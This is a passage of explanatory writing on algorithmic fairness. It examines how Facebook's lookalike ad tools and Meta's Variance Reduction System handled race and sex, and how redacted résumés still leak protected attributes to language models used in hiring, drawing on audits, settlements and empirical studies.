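In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing advertisements. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook created a restricted version of its lookalike tool for housing, jobs and credit, called Special Ad Audiences. The tool could consider users' country, region, profession and field of study, but not the profile fields for age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" or zip code. This was unawareness with several obvious proxies removed as well. But an advertiser could still upload a list of only men, and the tool would look for users similar to them.

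### Testing the tool with voter lists

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the restriction made a difference. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina, which include gender, age and, in North Carolina, race. From these they built lists of 10,000 people with a known make-up, such as all women or 80% men. They had Facebook create an ordinary lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each list, then showed both audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine. Facebook did not check whether an advertisement labelled as housing, jobs or credit really was one, so the researchers could use identical advertisements with both tools.

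When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of viewers with the ordinary tool and 91.2% with the restricted one. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Viewers' ages also reflected the source lists. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 led to viewers with an average age of about 22, and lists of people aged 65 or over led to averages between 57 and 63.

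Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers estimated it from Facebook's forecasts of how many people an advertisement could reach. Suppose Facebook can reach 81,000 people on a large list of white voters, and 397,000 people in a lookalike audience. If excluding the white voters reduces the lookalike audience to 360,000, it contained about 37,000 of them, or 46% of the 81,000 Facebook could reach. Repeating this with a large list of Black voters and comparing the percentages shows whether the audience favours one group.

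| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

With the list of Black voters, the ordinary tool included Black voters at 3.8 times the rate of white voters, and the restricted tool included them at 5.1 times the rate. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with the restricted tool than with the ordinary one.

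The race results, which Sapiezynski and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive, are less certain than those for age and gender because most people in each audience did not appear in the voter records. The age and gender results have a different weakness. They describe who saw the advertisement rather than who was in the audience, and Facebook's delivery system adds its own skew between the two. Even with the ordinary tool, a list that was half men led to about 70% male viewers. The individual percentages are therefore hard to interpret, but the comparison between the tools is less affected because both used the same delivery system.

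Because single-group lists are unusual, the researchers also tested a more realistic case, in which an employer, here Facebook itself, looks for people similar to its current staff. They generated every possible fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million addresses, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. In the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of viewers were male, compared with 54% in an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers, compared with 15% in the random audience.

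### From the source list to the delivered advertisement

The employer example shows where the information got through:

1. **Source list.** The employer uploads its staff's email addresses. The list has no column for age or sex, but most of the people on it are young men.
2. **Similarity score.** Facebook looks for users whose behaviour resembles that of the staff. If everyone on the list were male, telling list members apart from other users would partly mean telling men from women.
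3. **Audience.** Facebook keeps the most similar users. The employer receives an audience that Facebook describes as built without age or gender.
4. **Delivered advertisement.** Facebook predicts which members of the audience are most likely to respond and favours them when it decides who sees the advertisement.

The 2019 restriction applied to the second step, but information about gender had already entered through the list in the first. Without the gender field, the system had one fewer way to recognise men, but it could still match the list better by finding them in other ways. If Facebook implemented the restriction correctly, as Sapiezynski and colleagues assume, changing the gender in a user's profile would not have moved that user into or out of the audience. The tool could therefore satisfy noninterference for the users it selected and still produce an audience that was almost entirely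 male.

The fourth step can create a skew even when the audience has none. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different job advertisements to the audience built from random phone numbers, which they expected to be roughly balanced. Women made up 72% of those who saw the advertisements for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those who saw the ones for jobs in artificial intelligence.

### The 2022 settlement

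In June 2022, the United States sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) alleged discrimination in Facebook's ad targeting options, lookalike tool and ad delivery. It alleged that even the restricted lookalike tool relied partly on protected characteristics, including sex. It also listed some of the data Facebook used to deliver ads, such as membership of groups with names like "Single Black Mothers" and the skin colour users chose for their cartoon avatars.

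Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing by the end of the year. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more similar in sex and estimated race to the people eligible to see it. Unlike the 2019 settlement, which restricted inputs, this one set a target for outcomes. Meta later voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements.

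### How the Variance Reduction System works

Whenever Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automated auction among the advertisements that could fill it. VRS changes the bids. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, describe a loop:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw. If women received 60% of these impressions (individual showings), women's target share is 60%.
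2. Once the advertisement is running, Meta counts its impressions in batches. It takes sex from users' profiles. It has no self-reported data on race, so a separate tool estimates race with BISG from surnames and zip codes, and returns only a total for each group, with random noise added.
3. Meta compares each group's share of impressions with its target share.
4. When the advertisement might be shown to a particular user, a controller receives an embedding of that user's data and is told which groups have had too few impressions so far. One controller handles sex and another handles race. Each votes on whether to raise the bid, and a tie counts as a no.
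5. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed factor if the vote is yes. In one version of the system, it lowers the bid if the vote is no.
6. The auction takes place, and any new impression goes into the next count.

The measure in step 3, which Meta calls variance, is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of impressions − target share|.

If the target is 50% women and 50% men, but women receive 60% of impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to meet the target.

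In a two-week trial, the version that could raise and lower bids reduced the share of advertisements with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

### A signal that crosses the barrier on purpose

The controller never receives anyone's recorded sex or estimated race, so VRS keeps a barrier around individual records. But it deliberately sends a summary of those records back to the decision side. The credit limits at German banks may have done something similar by accident. Changing the recorded sex of enough viewers would change which group appears underserved, and therefore the bids. VRS fails the noninterference standard by design, to get closer to independence among eligible users.

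The summary is useful only if the controller can identify users who are likely to belong to the underserved group. Meta leaves protected attributes, and features derived from them, out of the user embeddings, so the controller has to learn to do so from group totals.

Suppose women are underserved and a training batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men. The reward for the batch is 7 − 3 = 4, before noise. The controller's neural network receives the ten embeddings without sex labels and is trained to score each one so that the scores add up to 4. Over many batches, it can do this best by giving scores near +1 to embeddings typical of women and near −1 to those typical of men. It has then learned to predict sex without receiving any individual's sex. The system depends on this proxy reconstruction, as we would expect from the mathematical result of Generali Lince and colleagues.

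Each message across the barrier contains very little information. For sex, the controller needs only one yes-or-no value per advertisement, indicating whether women are underserved. But the controller also learned from the totals of many training batches, so a tight limit on each message doesn't limit what the decision side can learn from all the messages together.

### What the noise protects

Meta adds noise to the group totals to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one record has only a limited effect on the published result. Without the noise, someone who saw the count of Black viewers rise from 412 to 413 just after a particular person saw the advertisement could infer that person's estimated race. Counting impressions in batches also makes this inference harder.

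Patterns across a group remain detectable despite the noise, and VRS depends on this. After 100 batches, the total noise is typically about ten times as large as in one batch, but the count is about 100 times as large, so the relative error is about a tenth as large. The controller can therefore still learn what distinguishes the groups.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, question what the noise protects in the case of race, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can run BISG themselves. The noise also can't correct BISG's mistakes. Meta assigns people to a group when BISG gives a probability of at least 50%, so it would count as white the applicant called Jackson in the earlier example, who had a 73% chance of being white.

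The noise is an obstacle for auditors because Meta could say it caused a discrepancy between its figures and theirs. Imana and colleagues write that Meta's documentation doesn't give the batch size or the strength of the privacy guarantee.

### Compliance results

The settlement required an outside reviewer, paid by Meta and acceptable to the Justice Department, to check the results every four months. The consulting firm Guidehouse took the role, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta had met every target for May to August 2024. The table gives the results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

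| Attribute and maximum variance | Required share of advertisements | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both started from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, which weakens the confirmation. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for estimating race, but it accepted that cut-off as standard practice.

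The targets leave considerable room for unequal delivery. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give small and large advertisements the same weight. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing advertisements have a similar distribution, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though this isn't evidence that it has done so. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores other protected attributes, such as disability, and combinations of attributes, such as being a Black woman.

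### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for universities and for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch VRS on. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They included only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so that they could infer viewers' race from Meta's reports of where viewers lived.

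In all 18 pairs that measured variance for race, it was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with VRS, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with VRS. For gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's target shares, so they used the average shares among the advertisements with VRS. This is partly circular, since those advertisements will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white viewers, was close to the 43% and 57% among the voters Meta had matched to accounts, which makes the result more convincing.

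On average, advertisements with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six pairs, both groups saw less of the hair-care advertisement, so part of the greater equality came from showing it to fewer people overall.

The voluntary extension to jobs and credit had much less effect. The hair-care advertisement had 60% to 65% Black viewers without VRS, 55% to 60% when labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43% to 44% when labelled as housing. The comparison covers only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system less strictly where no court order required it.

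Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that uses the attributes openly. They split each $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. The result shows that equal delivery can cost less than it did with VRS. It doesn't prove that the barrier caused the extra cost, because the two methods also spend money differently.

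### After June 2026

Court oversight lasted until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and Meta's obligation to run VRS was due to end with it. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. About five more reporting periods should have followed before oversight ended. The weak results for jobs and credit give reason to doubt that Meta would keep the delivery of housing ads as equal without a legal target.

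### Is this a use of race?

A critic could say that VRS hides its use of race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, it has the same effect as using the demographic attributes directly. Two users whom Meta considers equally likely to respond to an advertisement may get different bids because one's data look more typical of an underserved group.

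Meta says that VRS doesn't use individual users' protected attributes. This is true of the recorded attributes, and it matters for privacy because the part of the system that sets bids never needs a table of users' races. It answers the equal-treatment objection less well, because the controller learns to respond to proxies for those attributes.

A better reply is that VRS raises bids for whichever group has received too few impressions, relative to an audience that the advertiser chose, and stops when the gap closes, so it doesn't favour a fixed group. The ordinary delivery system may already be steering advertisements by race through its predictions of who will click, so switching VRS off wouldn't make delivery neutral. Someone who objects to any decision that takes race into account can still reject this reply, because the correction is deliberate and the original skew may not be.

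The objection may be legally stronger for credit than for housing, because the 2026 version of Regulation B restricts proxies meant to help a group as well as those meant to harm one. It isn't clear whether a temporary correction towards the make-up of the eligible audience would count as helping a group, or whether a lender would be responsible for a correction that Meta made on its behalf.

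## Redacted résumés read by language models

Employers that want to keep race and sex out of hiring often redact résumés, deleting names, pronouns and photographs before anyone judges the applicants. The reader is increasingly a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can score an applicant, compare two applicants or summarise a file. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which software masks the personal information in a résumé and passes a standardised version to downstream models.

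Redaction fails only if the model infers an applicant's race or sex from the redacted résumé and then treats the applicant differently because of it. Models can often infer these attributes, but the evidence that doing so changes their decisions is much more mixed.

### Two early warnings

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise people's occupations from online biographies. Even after they removed explicit gender words, such as names and pronouns, the classifiers' reliability still differed between the sexes.

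In a French trial of redaction with human recruiters, the public employment service randomly assigned participating firms to receive either anonymous résumés or ones with names. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when résumés were anonymous.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms chose whether to take part, and those that did may have been unusually favourable to minority candidates, in which case hiding names removed an advantage. They also argue that anonymity stopped recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter might overlook a spell of unemployment if they know the applicant belongs to a group that faces discrimination, but not if the résumé hides this. Gillis's hypothetical lender had the same problem when it gave everyone without a college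 education the same estimate of ability.

### One résumé after redaction

Suppose Keisha Williams, a fictional applicant, wants a job as a systems analyst. The employer's software deletes names, pronouns, photographs and contact details.

| In the original file | After redaction | What it may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Keisha Williams (she/her), photograph, email, street address | Deleted | Nothing |
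| BSc, Howard University, 1998 | Unchanged | Race, because Howard is a historically Black university; an age of about 50 |
| Waitress, Washington, 1996–1998 | Unchanged, unless the software also replaces gendered job titles | Sex |
| Systems analyst, 1998–2009 and 2014 to present | Unchanged | Possibly sex, from the five-year gap |
| Speaker, Grace Hopper Celebration | Unchanged, or with the name "Grace Hopper" deleted | Sex, because this is a conference for women in computing |
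| Hobbies: ballet | Unchanged | Sex |
| "Worked collaboratively with three teams" | Unchanged | Sex, very weakly |

None of these cues is conclusive, but they add up in the same way as the weak proxies in a loan file.

Stricter redaction can remove relevant information. Replacing "Howard University" with "a university" hides the quality of the degree, and deleting dates hides how much experience the applicant has. Some deletions could even hurt her. If the original résumé explained the gap as time spent raising a child, software that deleted the explanation because it hinted at her sex would leave five years unexplained. Anonymity may have harmed French candidates in a similar way.

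### How much a model can infer

Researchers can measure how much information about a protected attribute gets past a barrier by training a model, called an attribute probe, to predict the attribute from whatever crosses it. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. They paired men with women who had similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000 résumés, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning that men and women do different jobs.

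| Removed from the résumé | Probe | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | BigBird, a neural language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

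Ordinary redaction therefore removed less than half of the signal in word frequencies, and a model that also used context recovered much of what was removed. An AUC of 0.82 is close to what three of the independent 70/30 features described earlier would give. The words most indicative of women included "hopper", "grace" and "ballet", while "eagle" and "scout" indicated men.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its accuracy didn't fall until they had removed enough words to bring the gender AUC down to about 0.70. However, they didn't retrain BigBird after each deletion. A new probe trained on the stripped text might have found clues that the old one missed, so the lowest figures in the table are probably too low.

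Current language models can make such inferences without special training. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. The models' F1 scores were at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it.

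The languages listed on a résumé revealed ethnicity. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about as high for ethnicity with only the languages as with every cue, but its score fell to 0.13 without them. The score for gender rose as cues accumulated, from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

These scores are high partly because Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical cues, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women. In the real résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, deleting hobbies made almost no difference. That earlier study is a better guide to how much an ordinary résumé reveals, while the Singapore results show what a model can do with strong cues.

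An employer could delete the languages from each résumé. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether that would be enough by giving all 620 of their Australian résumés the same line, "English (Professional proficiency)". The résumés differed only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The models identified the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model, so an employer can't assume that other models will miss what one model misses.

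Age is often easy to estimate from a graduation year, because people usually finish a first degree in their early twenties. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring audit, includes graduation years in its test profiles, one of which signals an older white man. Writing style is a less reliable guide. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts by writers of known age, chosen because they didn't fit the usual link between formal writing and greater age. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was poorly calibrated. A wrong guess can still do harm, because a young applicant who writes formally could suffer from a bias against older workers.

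There is less evidence on places and career gaps. A home town could work like the address in BISG, but it is a much coarser clue than a neighbourhood. *BiasLab* (2026) tested whether ten models agree that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, and the answers of all ten leaned towards agreement. These answers are only stated opinions, so they don't show whether the models infer motherhood from a gap or mark an applicant down for it.

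### Whether the inference changes the decision

Tan and colleagues found that cues left after redaction affected decisions. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with the cues and the same résumé without the section containing them, or declared a tie. In another, it scored each résumé out of 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Averaged over 18 models, the gap between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups was 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests.

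Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would appear by chance. But the order of the groups was similar across models, which is harder to explain by chance. Chinese men most often ranked first, and Malay and Indian women tended to rank near the bottom.

The models may have been responding to the activities themselves rather than to what they implied about ethnicity or sex. A robotics club, for example, could be a real advantage for an engineer. Tan and colleagues checked this by varying only the stated language, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tested. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model might still treat Mandarin as useful for business in Singapore.

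Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on decisions, even though their models could often identify the applicant's background. Most models shortlisted every applicant, and when the models scored applicants out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points.

The two studies set different tasks. Chen and Xiao's applicants met all the mandatory criteria and most of the desirable ones, so there was little reason to reject anyone. Tan and colleagues deliberately gave their applicants small weaknesses. Counting top scores also magnifies tiny differences, because a single point can decide who comes first. Those differences matter to applicants when an employer interviews only the top few, but magnifying them makes the measure noisy. In Chen and Xiao's data, the groups' order on this measure changed unpredictably from one model to another.

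*Beyond the Name* also shows that a test's design can create a gap in selection rates. When the researchers made the models choose between two applicants, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they preferred résumés with an extra section. Those tendencies produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in one comparison with Anglo applicants, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

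Tan and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by allowing ties and testing every pair in both orders. But an employer with ten interview slots has to break some ties, and if it asks the model to choose, the order of the files may decide who gets an interview. A preference for longer résumés could explain why their models didn't treat the versions with and without cues equally, but it wouldn't explain the differences between groups, because every group's résumés had the extra section.

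### From simple prompts to realistic hiring material

Models that look fair in a short test can behave differently when the prompt resembles real hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They varied the names and pronouns on real IT résumés so that the same qualifications appeared to belong to a Black or white man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the applicant. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller ones that anyone can download.

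Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another explicitly ruled out both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and differences in interview rates were close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page to the prompt. The gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11 for Mistral Small, one of the downloadable models, when the material came from Meta. The three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason briefly first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Gaps reached 12 points when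 averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with individual instructions.

All these gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that mention the value of varied backgrounds and might have encouraged this pattern. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

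Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with another model, and found none. Claude 4 Sonnet's explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her government IT experience was transferable. Its explanation for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was partly that he lacked experience in modern technology companies. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable. Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied between models and the overall pattern could be due to chance.

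Most of these tests left the names in, so they show how a model reacts to an attribute it can see. In the experiment most relevant to redaction, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés and added only membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. With Meta's company text in the prompt, the downloadable models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. Across this experiment and a separate one with names, the largest gap was 7.6 points.

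Colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were reacting to race. Karvonen and Marks's strongest evidence comes from changing the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the model read short scenarios about people with explicit or implied demographic attributes, and calculated how the average activations differed between groups. This gave them a direction u for race and another for gender. They then replaced each activation v with

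v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages −2 and the other +4, the edit sets every applicant's value to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

Removing the race direction sharply reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found that direction in material unrelated to these colleges. If the models had been reacting only to prestige, the edit should have made little difference. This is the best evidence here that a model can infer race from a redacted résumé and use it in a decision.

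Across all the tests, the edit usually reduced gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test after the edit, but another lost 3.7 points. The edit could also change how many people got an interview. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this increase seems too large for that. Closing a 12-point gap between two equal-sized groups by raising the lower one would increase the overall rate by only 6 points.

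An employer also needs access to a model's internal calculations to make the edit, which it normally lacks with a commercial model.

### Small and reversed gaps

Other experiments have found smaller gaps, often in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in the paper's benchmark, a field experiment on large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

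The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, ten later models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap for either race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct early biases overshot and then settled closer to neutral. This explanation fits the OpenAI models they tested, but they had no direct evidence about how the companies trained their models.

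Their prompts named the employer, job and location but included nothing about company culture and no instruction to be selective. This may be one reason the gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, although the models and résumés also differed.

Names can change many individual decisions even when the average gap is small. In Gao and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the name changed the decision in 15% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

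The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks the model to do. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A system could therefore favour women when it selects people for interview and men when it suggests their pay.

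This study also indicates how much of such a gap redaction might remove. The two versions differed in their names, titles and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. In a separate test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied these elements independently. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role, whereas the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so redacting them would have left the rest.

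But part of that remainder may not be bias. A technical lead and a people manager have different skills, and the jobs that need those skills may pay differently. Still, applicants with the same work history may describe it differently because of their sex, and redaction does not correct for this.

If a model favours Black applicants or women when résumés include their names, effective redaction would reduce their chances, as equal treatment requires. An employer that introduced redaction to increase diversity might be surprised by this result, as the organisers of the French trial were.

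### When one model summarises and another decides

Many hiring systems use several models, so the stage at which they redact a résumé can matter as much as what they delete. If one model sees the applicant's name while summarizing the résumé for another, the name can affect the summary even if the name is removed before the second model reads it.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million model-written résumé summaries. They gave each of 1,073 artificial résumés eight names, one for each sex in four racial or ethnic groups. A model then wrote three factual sentences about the applicant and a fourth on how well they suited the job. The instructions prohibited mentioning sensitive attributes, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name. None contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

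Changing the applicant's name hardly affected the factual sentences, but it sometimes changed the fourth sentence. For the same applicant for a chief executive's job, that sentence mentioned the "ability to direct staff" under one name and credited the applicant with staff management and fiscal accountability under another. Most differences were tiny, but a minority of cases had large ones.

The researchers then had a second model score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on either the original résumé with its name, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary. The table shows the results for summaries by Gemma, the model whose fourth sentences varied most. The last column gives the share of name pairs in which one version scored at least 6 and the other scored lower.

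| Scoring model | What it read | Scores for the same applicant differed by 2 or more | Pairs on opposite sides of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé with name | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé with name | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

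When the scoring models read the named résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these differences became negligible, but an individual's score depended more on which name the first model had seen. Of the three standards for a barrier, the sentence nearly met independence but failed noninterference. An audit that compared group averages would have missed the name's effect on individual scores.

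Much of this instability had little to do with race or sex. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the sentence's tone, running the model again with the same name did too. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running the summariser twice on every file and sending the unstable cases to a person. This would catch about three-quarters of the risky cases without anyone knowing an applicant's group. Letting the second model read the factual sentences too also helped considerably.

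A summary or rewritten résumé can also reveal the attribute itself. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 names that were male or female and German or Turkish. The researchers then deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple probe based on word frequencies still predicted whether a résumé had been written for a woman, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for a version of Qwen 3.

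The clue to gender was mainly the choice between near-synonyms. For women, the models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for specialist. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, whose male and female forms the researchers had merged, and Gemini tended to write *Profi*. A reader would probably not notice this in a single résumé. The probe did little better than chance at telling German names from Turkish ones, so how much leaked depended on the attribute. The researchers didn't test whether the word choice would affect a hiring decision.

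Redacting the file before the first model reads it would prevent both problems if the employer controls that model. But applicants increasingly use AI to write their résumés, and the model they use may have access to their name. The traces are then already in the text when the employer receives it. Leininger and colleagues recommend that applicants leave their names out of their prompts.

### Retrieval stores and shared memory

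A retrieval system may filter résumés before any model reads them closely. It converts each résumé and the job advertisement into embeddings, or numerical summaries, and selects the résumés whose embeddings are closest to the advertisement's.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four such systems on résumés with names. When they changed the name on a top-five résumé to one that signalled a different race or sex, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. The systems favoured different groups. In the top 10% of one system's results, white women were the largest group for 48% of the jobs or occupations tested, while in another's, white men were the largest group for 73%.

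Changes unrelated to race or sex, such as a few typing errors or different line breaks, sometimes altered the rankings as much as changes that signaled race or sex. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suspect that part of the effect comes from the models' general sensitivity to small changes in the text. Applicants are affected either way, but redaction would remove only the part of the effect that comes from the name.

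Redaction would remove even that part only if it happened before the system computed the embeddings. If an employer stores an embedding of each original file and redacts the text only when it passes a résumé to the ranking model, the model receives no names, but names have already influenced which résumés reach it.

Memory shared between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, could create a similar gap, though none of these hiring experiments tested it. For example, one agent might arrange interviews while another ranks redacted résumés, and both might be able to search the same notes. If an applicant emails the first agent to say that she is on maternity leave until May, the agent might record this so that it can schedule her interview. The ranking agent could then retrieve the note when it searches for information about her candidate number.

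This is direct access through a shared store, and the remedy is the same as for a bank or lender. The employer would need separate memories for the agents allowed to see personal information and those that rank applicants, with a log of anything that passes between them. To test the separation, the employer would have to clear every stored summary, embedding and note, then start from the original file, as with the lender's race field.

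## Removing race or sex from what a neural network has learned

Redacting a résumé requires finding and deleting the words that reveal race or sex. A chest X-ray has no such words, so a hospital that wants to keep race out of an X-ray model has to put the barrier inside the model or on the embeddings that one model passes to another.

### Race in X-ray images

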